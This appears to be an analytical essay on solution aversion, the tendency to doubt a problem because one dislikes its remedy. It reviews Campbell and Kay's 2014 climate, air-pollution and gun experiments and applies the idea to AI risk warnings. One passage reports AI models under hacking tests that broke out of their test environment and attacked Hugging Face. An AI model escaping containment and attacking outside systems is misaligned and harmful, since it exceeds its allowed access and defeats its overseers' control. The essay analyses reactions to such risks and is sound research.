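# Solution aversion and resistance to AI risks whose remedies threaten industry

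## What solution aversion is and how it might apply to AI

In 2014 two Duke University researchers published an experiment in which US Republicans read a claim that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees this century, along with a policy for dealing with the warming. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* reports that 22% accepted a rise of at least that size when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market.

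Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, introduced the term for doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy associated with it. The remedy is whatever policy people think the problem calls for, whether or not the problem logically requires it. Climate change does not strictly require a carbon tax, but if people expect one to follow from admitting the problem, their dislike of the tax can still lead them to doubt climate change. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, add the opposite pattern, "solution attraction", in which people exaggerate a problem because its remedy suits their politics.

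Solution aversion is a special case of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. *Tea Party Health Narratives and Belief Polarization* describes how people look for information that supports what they already prefer, find it more convincing, and argue against information that does not. Campbell and Kay propose that people often reject a forecast of disaster because they dislike the policy that seems to come with it, rather than because the disaster is frightening to think about. This makes the idea more useful than a general claim that people are biased, because it predicts that those who deny a problem will be the people its remedy threatens.

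Artificial intelligence is an obvious place to look for solution aversion. Researchers, officials and some heads of AI companies warn of several dangers, and the policies that would address them differ enormously in how much they would cost AI companies. If solution aversion operates here, people will disbelieve some warnings more than others for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Belief in a problem and support for a remedy

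It is easy to confuse three judgements: how likely a problem is, how bad it would be, and whether a given remedy is worth its cost. Solution aversion concerns the first two. Disliking a remedy because it costs too much is ordinary policy disagreement and is not irrational. In *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, Lauderdale and Blumenau make similar distinctions for politics in general: voters may disagree about how bad an outcome is for those it affects, how common it is, or whether government action can fix it.

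A small calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose that a problem would cause a loss L, that someone puts its probability at p, and that a remedy costing C would prevent it completely. The remedy pays when

p × L > C.

Suppose the loss L is 100 and its probability p is 10%, so the expected loss is 10. A remedy is then worth adopting if it costs 5 but not if it costs 30.

Opposing a remedy does not show that someone discounts the problem. Suppose two people both believe the 10% figure. One counts the burden of the remedy as 5, while the other, who works in the industry that would bear it, counts it as 30. They will vote differently even though they agree completely about the danger.

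Solution aversion begins only if the second person, after learning what the costly remedy would cost, lowers the 10% estimate to, say, 3%. (Cutting the loss from 100 to 30 would have the same effect.) This person didn't need the revision to reject the costly remedy, which already wasn't worth its cost at 10%. But the revision lowers the expected loss to 3, so the cheap remedy, which costs 5, is no longer worth it either. Disliking one drastic policy can therefore lead someone to reject modest policies they would otherwise have accepted.

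When the loss is very large, as in warnings about human extinction, even a small probability can justify a remedy. With L at 10,000, a remedy costing 30 is worth adopting at any probability above 0.3%. Complaints about cost will therefore do little to help someone who opposes it, and they will probably argue instead that the danger is remote or that the remedy would not work. (If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 3%.) This makes motive hard to detect, because people who sincerely think the danger negligible will make the same argument as people who have talked themselves into thinking so.

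Survey data have the same problem. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters separate questions about how likely and how bad 18 AI risks were, and how fast AI development should go. Both groups thought existential risks such as the collapse of civilization were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but far more damaging. The voters rated the risks as more likely and worse than the experts did, and wanted slower development.

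This could be solution aversion among the experts, all of whom had published at leading machine learning conferences and many of whom presumably would not welcome a slowdown. But the same pattern would appear if beliefs about the danger shaped views on the remedy, since people who think a danger is more likely have more reason to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the experts are complacent, perhaps because of their incentives, or the voters are alarmist. Asking about belief in the danger and support for the remedy separately is necessary, but it does not show which influences the other.

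### Loss of control and misuse

One of the two kinds of warning that matter most for the AI case concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called this the first real-world instance of the scenario researchers had long worried about.

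In a misuse account, the danger is that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons-making. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a warning from an international group of experts that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

The distinction is standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under "malicious use", and loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside reliability problems. The distinction depends on whether any person intended the harm, not on the type of damage. Criminals with an AI tool could have broken into Hugging Face too, and compromised its systems just as badly. Lawmakers can aim a rule at a culprit who intended the harm, but when nobody did, the source of the danger is the system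 itself, and attention turns to whoever is building it.

### The hypothesis

The strongest form of the hypothesis about AI is that people attached to the industry, whether through money, work or a conviction that their country must stay ahead in AI, will doubt loss-of-control accounts more than misuse accounts, even when the evidence for both is equally good. The reasoning is that people hear a loss-of-control account as a call to slow down frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, but hear a misuse account as a call for targeted controls, rules aimed at a particular harmful use or user that let development continue at its usual pace.

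The argument has three links and needs all of them:

1. Audiences tie loss-of-control accounts to slowing frontier development, and misuse accounts to targeted controls.
2. Audiences attached to the industry dislike a slowdown much more than they dislike targeted controls.
3. This dislike lowers their belief that loss of control is likely or serious.

Many people who warn about AI also call for a slowdown. The best-known example is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which asked AI labs to pause their giant experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the letter's central worry, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In October 2025 another group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a pause on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans, until someone proves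 it safe and controllable. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that AI "doomers" had lost their foothold with US policymakers. The solution aversion hypothesis would predict this loss of influence, but it has many possible causes, and Axios did not identify one.

Still, warnings about AI are less closely tied to a slowdown than these appeals suggest. After the Hugging Face attack, Booth's sources discussed measures including legal duties to disclose such incidents, stronger containment during tests, and real-time monitoring to catch misbehaving systems. A developer could adopt all of these and keep training new models. Warnings about misuse can also lead to drastic remedies. Someone worried about bioweapons might want to forbid the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and this would be drastic for a company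 whose business is releasing them. So the type of warning does not determine the remedy. Solution aversion depends on the remedy that a particular audience has in mind when it hears the warning, and this may change from year to year.

There is suggestive evidence that ordinary citizens dislike some remedies more than others. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups from July and August 2026 that recorded how conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept. But participants in the first round supported six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief in a risk and support for its remedies move together. Investors or industry lobbyists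 might also react quite differently from these members of the public.

The same research suggests a rival explanation for doubt, which is that people may lack a real example of the danger. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to argue for taking catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants stopped treating the future dangers as far-fetched. This was not a controlled comparison, since other parts of the script changed too (the new version openly admitted that the risks sound like science fiction). Even so, it suggests that a good deal of disbelief about loss of control may have nothing to do with remedies.

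### The missing experiment

The hypothesis's distinctive claim is that disliking a remedy lowers belief in the problem, and this claim has the least evidence. No published study appears to have tested solution aversion on AI risk by varying the remedy proposed for an AI danger and then measuring belief in the danger. Several studies are similar enough to be mistaken for such a test.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" before showing them any policy options, so the options could not have influenced their answers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children mobilized them most. That experiment varied the danger but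 not the remedy, and existential risk may have done badly simply because it feels remote.

Studies of experts also leave the question of motive open. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Unfamiliarity would produce doubt even in people with no motive to doubt. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about causes and effects. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and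 whether people could recover from failures.

Solution aversion, if it exists here, works by changing people's forecasts, so we would see a dispute over forecasts with or without it. The fact that the speakers disagree about what will happen, rather than about policy or values, is therefore not evidence against solution aversion. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

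The best reason to take the hypothesis seriously comes from outside AI. In four experiments on issues that did not divide Americans by ideology, Kafka and colleagues found that such an issue could become divisive once they paired it with a liberal or a conservative solution. AI policy may be in a similar position. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 US state legislators and studied debates in three states. They describe early AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and list "preferred policy tools" among four things that could trigger a partisan split. This makes the mechanism plausible for AI but doesn't show that it operates, because parties can disagree about tools while agreeing about the danger.

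### What a policy episode would have to show

Without an experiment, the evidence has to come from real political episodes, and it is easy to read too much into these. An episode supports the hypothesis if belief in the threat changes when the remedy does. For example, a senator might dismiss loss of control over AI as fantasy while a bill would cap the training of large models, then call it a serious danger once the bill requires only incident reports. That would be real evidence if nothing else important happened in between. If the senator had said throughout that the danger was serious and the cap was a bad idea, the episode would count against the hypothesis, however hard the senator fought the bill.

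A veto, a "no" vote or a lobbying campaign is very weak evidence of solution aversion on its own. It is also weak evidence when an official accepts accounts of AI misuse but rejects accounts of loss of control, because the two risks differ in many ways besides their remedies. For example, people are used to hearing about criminals using new tools, but until recently they knew of machines acting against their makers mainly from films.

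When belief in a risk shifts after its proposed remedy changes, something else may have caused the shift. A striking incident may have occurred in the same month. A new bill may also have a new sponsor, and listeners may trust a warning less because the speaker seems to have wanted the remedy anyway. Politicians and companies also choose their public words for effect, so a lobbyist who calls a danger imaginary may still privately think it real. Statements against the speaker's own interests, such as an official conceding a danger when doing so hurts political allies, deserve more weight than convenient ones.

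## The 2014 experiments on climate change and air pollution

Campbell and Kay tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. Their first study, a survey, found that people who doubted climate science also tended to expect climate policy to hurt the economy. Their second was an experiment that varied the policy to see whether belief changed with it. The third, on air pollution, tested whether the people most attached to free markets reacted most strongly, and the fourth, on crime, tested for the same effect among supporters of gun control. The climate experiment, which produced the famous percentages, included only 40 Republicans.

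### The survey

In Study 1, 95 Republicans and 94 Democrats said whether they agreed with a warming forecast from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Agreement was 60% among Republicans and about 81% among Democrats.

The participants also rated how much humans were causing climate change, how the solutions would affect the economy, and how strongly they endorsed free markets. NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) quotes the averages. Republicans scored 4.83 on human causation and Democrats 6.49. Republicans expected climate policy to do mild economic harm, with an average of −0.42, while Democrats expected a mild benefit, with an average of 0.55. Republicans endorsed free markets much more strongly, averaging 82 compared with 59 for Democrats.

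Campbell and Kay then ran a mediation analysis, which splits a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third factor and a part that doesn't:

total gap = (a × b) + remaining gap.

Here a is the difference between the parties in how they expect climate policy to affect the economy, and b is how much belief in climate science rises with each extra point of economic optimism among people of the same party. If Republicans are more pessimistic about the policies, and more pessimistic people are also more sceptical of the science whatever their party, then a × b accounts for some of the gap in belief between the parties. Campbell and Kay found this pattern, and in this sense economic expectations "mediated" the party difference.

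The parties' ratings of human causation differ by 1.66 points, and their economic expectations differ by 0.97 points. If each point of economic expectation went with 0.3 points of belief, the economic route would account for about 0.29 of the 1.66 points. Given how widely answers varied within each party, each point of expectation could go with at most about 0.76 points of belief, even if economic expectations predicted climate beliefs perfectly. The economic route could therefore explain at most about 44% of the gap, and in practice surely a good deal less, since survey answers never line up perfectly, although noisy questions can hide a stronger link. The paper's abstract is suitably careful, describing Republican scepticism as something that "may be partly attributable" to a clash between values and remedies.

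The larger difficulty, as with the survey of AI experts and voters, is the direction of causation. Someone who already believes that humans aren't warming the planet would see a carbon tax as all cost and no benefit, and could reasonably conclude that it would hurt the economy. Or both opinions may have come from the same source, such as a favourite news channel that attacks climate science and climate policy in the same broadcast. Solution aversion predicts the correlation found in the survey, but either of these explanations would produce it too. The mediation arithmetic would also work equally well if belief in the science and belief about the economy were swapped.

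### The climate experiment

To test which way the influence runs, Campbell and Kay varied the remedy in Study 2 and kept everything else the same. They gave 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans a statement, attributed to the IPCC, that worldwide temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the 21st century and that humans were responsible for the changing climate. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), a Bangor Daily News column by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the two policies that accompanied the statement. One version recommended that the United States impose restrictive regulations to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the other recommended that the country profit by leading the world in green technology.

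According to VICE News, the participants then answered questions about how far temperatures would rise, whether humans were contributing, and whether humans could fix the problem.

Among Republicans, 68% of those who read the market-friendly version accepted that warming is real and human-caused, compared with 33% of those who read the regulatory version. Acceptance among Democrats differed little between the two versions, at 93% and 92% respectively.

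This is much better evidence than the survey because chance decided which version each person read. Republicans in the two groups should therefore have started out with similar views, and their prior doubts about the climate could not have affected whether they read the regulatory text. Since the scientific claim was identical in both versions, a difference in belief must come from the policy text or from luck.

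The Democrats' stable responses are only weak evidence that they are not prone to solution aversion. More than nine in ten already accepted the science, so a welcome remedy could hardly raise belief further. Belief could have fallen, but neither text gave Democrats much reason to resist. Campbell told VICE News that the market-friendly policy was "not an intensive free market solution" of the kind Democrats would normally oppose, and that it still addressed something they cared about, fixing the environment. Study 2 therefore did not test whether Democrats would doubt climate change if accepting it meant, say, abolishing environmental agencies. The estimate is also imprecise. If about 40 Democrats read each version, a real shift of about ten points in either direction would fit the data.

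The two policy texts also differ in both ideology and expense. Regulation conflicts with a belief in free markets and, when described as "restrictive," also sounds expensive, while green technology fits that belief and is presented as profitable for the country. A Republican with no interest in economic philosophy who disliked spending money might have reacted the same way. Either reaction would be solution aversion in the broad sense, because both are a dislike of the remedy. But the difference matters for predicting who else will show the effect, since people who stand to lose money and people with ideological objections are often different people.

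### Which percentages measure what

Most 2014 coverage quoted the 55% and 22% figures from Duke's announcement. Those figures come from the same 40 Republicans' answers to a different question.

Duke University and VICE News both tie these figures to the size of the temperature rise. The paper's own wording, as NeuroLogica Blog quotes it, is the looser "agreement with the climate change science", which is probably why readers have taken the figures for a measure of belief in climate change. They don't quite measure that, because a person who expected a rise of 3 degrees would count as disagreeing, along with someone who expected no warming at all. The 68% and 33% are closer to what people usually mean by accepting or denying climate science.

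Sunstein's column gives another pair of figures, reporting that 64% of Republicans "agreed with the IPCC" when the remedy was green technology and 17% when it was regulation. These can't be the temperature answers with a different cut-off, because changing the cut-off couldn't raise one percentage and lower the other, and here one is higher than in the Duke figures and the other is lower. The column may draw on a further question or an earlier analysis. Its 47-point gap is the most dramatic version of the result, but the 55% and 22% are better supported.

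The same people gave all these answers, so the pairs do not confirm the effect independently. If chance had put more of the firm sceptics in the regulatory group, a difference between the groups would have appeared on every question.

### What 40 Republicans can show

The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how many people they represent. The estimate below is reconstructed from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

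Only two ways of dividing 40 Republicans yield 55% in the market-friendly group and 22% in the regulatory group, after rounding. These are 22 and 18 people, or 31 and 9. Random assignment would hardly ever produce 31 and 9, and that split couldn't give Sunstein's 64% and 17% either. The 22 and 18 split fits all three pairs of percentages.

| Measure | Market-friendly remedy (of 22) | Regulatory remedy (of 18) | Difference and 95% interval, in points |
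|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is real and human-caused | 15 people (68%) | 6 people (33%) | 35 (6 to 64) |
| Temperatures will rise at least as much as stated | 12 people (55%) | 4 people (22%) | 32 (4 to 61) |
| "Agreed with the IPCC", in Sunstein's column | 14 people (64%) | 3 people (17%) | 47 (21 to 73) |

The intervals give the range of true differences that would sit reasonably well with the data. For the first row, the standard error of the difference is

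√(0.68 × 0.32 / 22 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 18) ≈ 0.149,

and going 1.96 standard errors either side of 35 points gives a range from about 6 to about 64. (A method better suited to small groups gives 4 to 58.) At the bottom of that range the remedy hardly matters, and at the top it decides what most Republicans believe about the climate. The experiment is evidence that the effect exists in the predicted direction. As a measurement of its size it is close to useless.

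Even the evidence for the direction of the effect is fragile. If two of the 22 people in the market-friendly group had answered the other way, the interval would have included zero. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables like this one, puts the probability of a gap at least this unusual at about 5.5% if the remedy made no difference, just above the customary 5% threshold. The more common test, which relies on an approximation, gives about 3%. Which side of 5% the result falls on matters little, but a result this close to the threshold is not enough to support a whole theory.

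Small experiments that detect an effect also tend to overestimate it. With groups of 22 and 18, a difference has to reach roughly 30 points to be statistically significant on a conventional test. If the true effect were 15 points, which would still be politically important, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six, and the effect it reported would then be about twice the real one or more. Because journals prefer to publish positive results, later and larger studies will probably find an effect smaller than the 35 points found with 40 people. The 2026 megastudy, a single large trial comparing many interventions, is a much better guide to the size of the effect.

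Little of this appeared in the press coverage. Sunstein wrote of "a large number of participants", which is hard to reconcile with there being only 40 Republicans. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) collected the coverage, including a headline from the conservative outlet Newsmax that the research "reveals root of GOP aversion to climate science". The researchers claimed less, noting in Duke University's announcement that other factors influence how people see the policy implications of science, and that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. Campbell told Physics Today that solution aversion "puts a label and framework around" something that theories of motivated reasoning had already suggested, and that the research contributed partly by running controlled tests across several subjects. That seems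 about right, so the case for solution aversion never depended on the climate experiment alone.

### Air pollution and belief in free markets

Comparing the parties is an imprecise test of the theory, because Republicans and Democrats differ not only in their attitude to markets but also in which news they follow, how much they trust scientists, and whom they regard as allies. A Republican who reads a climate statistic next to a call for regulation could reject both because regulation conflicts with a belief in free markets. The reader could equally reject them out of party loyalty, because the combination sounds like a Democratic talking point.

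For Study 3, Campbell and Kay recruited only Republicans, 120 in all, and changed the subject to the harm air pollution does to people's health. Participants read a statistic about this harm, along with either a market-friendly remedy or a government one. Bangor Daily News attributes the scientific position to the American Lung Association, a health charity.

The interesting result was an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Republicans with unusually strong free-market convictions were the ones especially likely to accept the health claim when a market-friendly remedy came with it. One can write the relationship as

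acceptance = b₀ + b₁M + b₂F + b₃(M × F),

where M is 1 for the market-friendly remedy and 0 for the government one, and F is the strength of a person's belief in free markets. Moving someone from the government remedy to the market-friendly one then changes acceptance by b₁ + b₃F. If Republicans were simply following their party, the switch should affect them all to much the same degree, and b₃ would be near zero. If they are reacting to a remedy that conflicts with what they believe about markets, the switch should do more to those who believe it more strongly, so b₃ should be positive. It was.

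This pattern supports the theory better than the party gap does because it has fewer rival explanations. General distrust of environmental science among Republicans, for instance, would lower acceptance under both remedies without changing the difference between them. Campbell drew the same conclusion, telling VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership." Air pollution is also a useful test because it has been less partisan than climate change, so participants probably had fewer ready-made opinions about the statistic they were shown.

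A plausible explanation for ideology's effect is cognitive coherence, the tendency to hold beliefs that support one another. Campbell and Kay make this connection, according to NeuroLogica Blog. Committed free-marketeers can consistently accept that polluted air damages people's lungs and still reject a new regulation, but this is uncomfortable because it means admitting that people are being hurt while opposing a measure that would help them. Deciding that the harm is exaggerated removes the discomfort. A stronger commitment to markets increases the discomfort, and with it the temptation for people to adjust their view of the facts.

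Study 3 does not settle the matter, because it randomized which remedy people read about but could not randomize their convictions about free markets. Republicans who hold those convictions most strongly may also follow politics more closely or identify more with the party. In that case b₃ would reflect these traits as well, and party loyalty could still explain part of the result. An analysis could adjust for such traits, but only if they were measured.

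The other problem is again the small sample, which gives a much less precise estimate of an interaction than of a simple difference. If the 120 Republicans were split into a half with stronger market beliefs and a half with weaker ones, the margin of error on the difference between the remedy's effects in the two halves would be twice the margin on the overall effect. Using the full range of F instead of two halves recovers some of the lost precision. With 120 people, the interaction would still have to be quite large to be detected, so its apparent strength is suspect for the same reason as the 35 points in the climate experiment.

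Still, Study 3 makes the climate result more believable. Different people, reading about air pollution instead of climate change, reacted in the direction the theory predicts, and the reaction was strongest in the group the theory predicts would react most.

### Who took part

Campbell and Kay recruited their participants online and acknowledge that partisans found this way may be atypical. They cite a 2013 critique written for the Cultural Cognition Project by Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies science communication. Kahan argued that samples from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, aren't valid for studying ideologically motivated reasoning about subjects such as climate change, gun control and nuclear power.

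A later post from the Cultural Cognition Project lists some of the reasons. Conservatives are scarce on Mechanical Turk, so those who use it are almost by definition unusual conservatives. Many workers have taken so many studies that their scores on a popular test of reflective thinking are unrealistically high. Some workers live outside the United States and hide their location. The climate experiment had two Democrats for every Republican, which supports at least the point that conservatives are scarce.

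Random assignment protects against part of this problem. Any unusual people among the 40 Republicans had the same chance of reading either text, so the comparison between the groups was fair for the people in it. Generalizing from them to Republicans at large is less reliable, and the likely direction of the error is unclear. If Republicans on Mechanical Turk lean libertarian, they dislike regulation more than most Republicans do, and the experiments overstate the effect. If they are lukewarm partisans, or foreigners pretending to be American, the experiments probably understate it. Practised participants might also notice that a statistic and a policy were paired deliberately, and guess what the researchers hope to find.

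Kahan nevertheless called the study "a very solid piece of research" in VICE News. He complained that more laboratory work would add little by that stage, and that researchers needed to find out which effects could be reproduced in the field. He had in mind cases like Palm Beach County in Florida, where advocates won over a sceptical board of commissioners by talking about local floods and leaving out the national argument about climate change. The board agreed to move roads that kept flooding. This success differs from the kind solution aversion predicts, because the advocates changed how they described the problem, not what they proposed to do about it. The journalist Chris Mooney was cautious for a similar reason. Physics Today reports that he warned against assuming that praise for clean energy as a free-market solution would make the climate issue less polarized.

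### The missing baseline

Every account of the climate experiment describes two versions of the text, both containing a remedy, so no group read the warming statistic on its own. We can compare 68% with 33%, but we don't know how the Republicans would have responded to a text that mentioned no policy.

The published result fits three explanations equally well, depending on how many participants would have accepted the science with no remedy mentioned. If 68% would have, the market-friendly remedy had no effect and the prospect of regulation lowered belief by 35 points, which is pure solution aversion. If 33% would have, regulation had no effect and the promise of profitable green technology raised belief by 35 points, which is solution attraction. If 50% would have, each effect accounts for about half of the difference. A result from the air-pollution experiment would be equally ambiguous,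 because that experiment also compared one remedy with another.

If attractive remedies increase belief in a problem but unattractive ones don't reduce it, then separating warnings of lost control from a slowdown would not make the industry more likely to believe them. The warnings would have to come with a remedy the industry liked.

Comparing the experiment with the survey weakly suggests that regulation lowered Republicans' belief in the IPCC's forecast, while green technology left it about the same. In Study 1, the survey, nobody was assigned a remedy and 60% of Republicans agreed with the forecast. In Study 2, the experiment, 55% accepted its temperature figure when the remedy was green technology, and 22% when it was regulation. The evidence is weak because the two studies asked different people different questions. Survey participants agreed or disagreed with a forecast put to them,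 while Duke's account of the experiment implies that participants gave their own view of how far temperatures would rise, which the researchers then compared with the forecast. It is easier to agree with an expert's number than to come up with one as high.

A group that read only the statistic would have helped. *Controversy matters*, a 2017 experiment on how people judge scientists who advocate policies, shows what such a design looks like. Participants read an op-ed by an invented scientist, Dr. Wilson, on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions gave only information about the dangers. Others added a call for laws to warn the public, and others a call for laws to regulate and mandate solutions. With an information-only group in place, researchers can see whether a proposal moves people up or down from where they would otherwise be. (The experiment concerned the scientist's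 credibility, so it does not fill the gap in the evidence about belief.)

Even that might not be enough for climate change. Most Republicans in 2014 already knew which policies usually came with climate warnings, and could think of regulation themselves when the text didn't mention it. A group that read only the statistic would then show some solution aversion too, and a market-friendly remedy might raise belief merely by removing a worry readers already had. In the data, this relief from aversion would look like attraction to the remedy. It would be cleaner to start with a problem that has no familiar remedy and isn't associated with a party, as Kafka and colleagues did. However, they measured how important or concerning people found an issue, not whether people accepted a scientific claim.

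## The 2014 experiment on crime, and whether the effect is a bias

The climate and air-pollution experiments found solution aversion among Republicans, so they could not show whether people on the left do the same when a remedy offends them. Campbell and Kay's fourth study tested this with gun laws. Its 198 participants read about violence by people who break into homes, a problem far removed from environmental science and free markets. (The largest sample in Duke University's announcement is 188, perhaps because the researchers left some people out of the analysis.)

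### Gun control and home intruders

Each participant read one of two articles. One argued that strict gun laws leave residents defenceless against intruders, which suggests loosening the laws. The other argued that loose gun laws arm intruders, which suggests tightening the laws. Participants then rated how severe a problem intruder violence was.

Gun-control supporters rated the problem as less severe if they had read the article blaming strict laws than if they had read the one blaming loose laws. The first group averaged about −0.55 and the second 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the average for the whole sample and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen supporter from the second group would give a higher rating than one from the first about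 70% of the time.

Among supporters of gun rights, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two articles. The effect of the article depended on what the reader already thought of gun control, which is the same kind of interaction as in the air-pollution experiment. A modest effect on gun-rights supporters could easily have gone undetected, because each article had about 100 readers and only some of them supported gun rights.

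A likely explanation for the one-sided result is that protection from violent intruders is one of the main reasons people give for keeping a gun. Opponents of gun control would weaken their own case by deciding that break-ins are rare or harmless, even when an article uses break-ins to argue for tighter laws. They may have thought of keeping a gun as the remedy whichever article they read.

The crime study extends the research to a second topic and, more importantly, to liberals. Campbell concluded in Duke's announcement that people deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center". One experiment on one liberal cause is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it does count against the idea that the earlier results merely reflected something peculiar to conservatives, such as a distrust of scientists.

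The two articles differ not only in their remedies but also in their explanations of why people die. In one, residents die because they have no gun, and in the other they die because the intruder has one. A gun-control supporter who thinks that guns in the home rarely save anyone will doubt that many people die for lack of one. If this reader takes the severity question to be about the deaths the article described, that doubt is enough to produce a low rating, whether or not the reader dislikes looser laws. The climate experiment avoided this flaw because both of its texts attributed the warming to humans.

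Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, describe a general version of the problem. Random assignment can show that a text changed people's answers, but it shows that motivation caused the change only if the text could affect answers in no other way, a condition statisticians call excludability. They argue that two of the most common designs often fail this condition. In "outcome switching", participants read about identical research methods that lead to either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In "party cues", the same information comes with an endorsement from either the reader's own side or the opposing one. Besides the motive, both designs change other things that affect reasoning. A surprising conclusion, for instance, gives even an impartial reader some reason to suspect the methods. The same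 objection applies to Campbell and Kay, although they switched remedies rather than conclusions or endorsements.

### Distrust of the speaker

In Duke's announcement, Campbell said that logically a proposed solution "should not influence one's belief in the problem". This would be right if people observed problems directly, but they usually hear about them from someone else, and the remedy that person proposes is a clue to why they are raising the alarm. A lobbyist who wants looser gun laws has a reason to talk about violent intruders whether they are common or rare. Trusting a warning less because the speaker seems to have wanted its remedy anyway is source inference, and it can be reasonable.

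A numerical example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a problem is 50% likely to be real. An honest speaker would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if the problem is real and 0.2 if it isn't, since honest people make mistakes. A partisan speaker wants the remedy regardless, and would raise the alarm with probability 0.9 either way. Let h be the probability the listener gives to the speaker being honest. If the problem is real, the chance of hearing an alarm is 0.9 whoever is speaking. If it isn't, the chance is

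0.2h + 0.9(1 − h).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives the listener's belief after hearing the alarm:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2h + 0.9(1 − h)).

| Probability that the speaker is honest | Chance of an alarm if there is no problem | Belief in the problem after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 50% |

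A listener whose trust in the speaker is 0.9 ends up thinking the claim is 77% likely, and one whose trust is 0.3 ends up at 57%. They started with the same belief and heard the same warning, and neither engaged in wishful thinking. The gap may look larger in a survey that asks people to agree or disagree. If people say they agree with claims they think are more than 60% likely, the trusting listener will agree and the suspicious one won't.

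Source inference can also make a warning more persuasive. Suppose the suspicious listener, with h at 0.3, thinks a partisan speaker would want to deny the problem and would never raise the alarm. The alarm then proves that the speaker is honest, and the listener's belief rises to 82%. This could explain part of the climate result without any bias. A Republican who assumes that climate scientists want more regulation may find them more believable when they recommend making money from green technology, because they no longer seem to be pushing for regulation.

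*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) tested whether people reason like this. In the model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses at random, and a biased speaker says whatever suits their side. The first study gave 145 British participants short dialogues set in an imaginary democracy. A character called Anne has no idea whether a new government policy is good, then hears what someone has said about it. The speaker is either a construction worker or the head of a policy research institute, and usually supports the government, usually supports the opposition, or is neutral. Participants estimated what Anne should now believe.

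Young and de-Wit fed each participant's ratings of the speakers into the model, without adjusting the model to fit the participants' answers. Its average predictions were never off by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Participants had no stake in Anne's opinion or in the policies of an invented country, so wishful thinking can hardly explain why they took bias into account. The study shows that people can discount biased speakers sensibly when someone describes the bias to them, but not that Campbell and Kay's participants were doing so.

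In the example, hearing an alarm also makes the listener slightly more suspicious of the speaker, because partisans raise the alarm more often than honest speakers do. The listener who began with h at 0.3 ends at about 0.21. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, people did revise their opinion of a speaker along with their belief in the claim, and speakers who said something expected gained credibility. Participants also lowered their belief in a claim when it came from an unreliable source. That can't happen in the example, where the worst speaker's warning leaves belief unchanged. So if a study added a group with no remedy, and an unwelcome remedy pushed belief below that group's level, either dislike of the remedy or strong distrust of the speaker could be the cause.

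Source inference can still be biased. The example takes h as given, but a listener may have arrived at 0.3 because it is comfortable to think badly of people who propose unwelcome laws. If so, the final belief will also be biased, even if the listener applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### Why the same answers fit both explanations

A third hypothetical listener trusts the speaker at 0.9 and so should arrive at 77%, but lowers the figure to 57% because they hate the remedy. A survey would record the same answer for this listener and the suspicious one, although only the third listener is biased.

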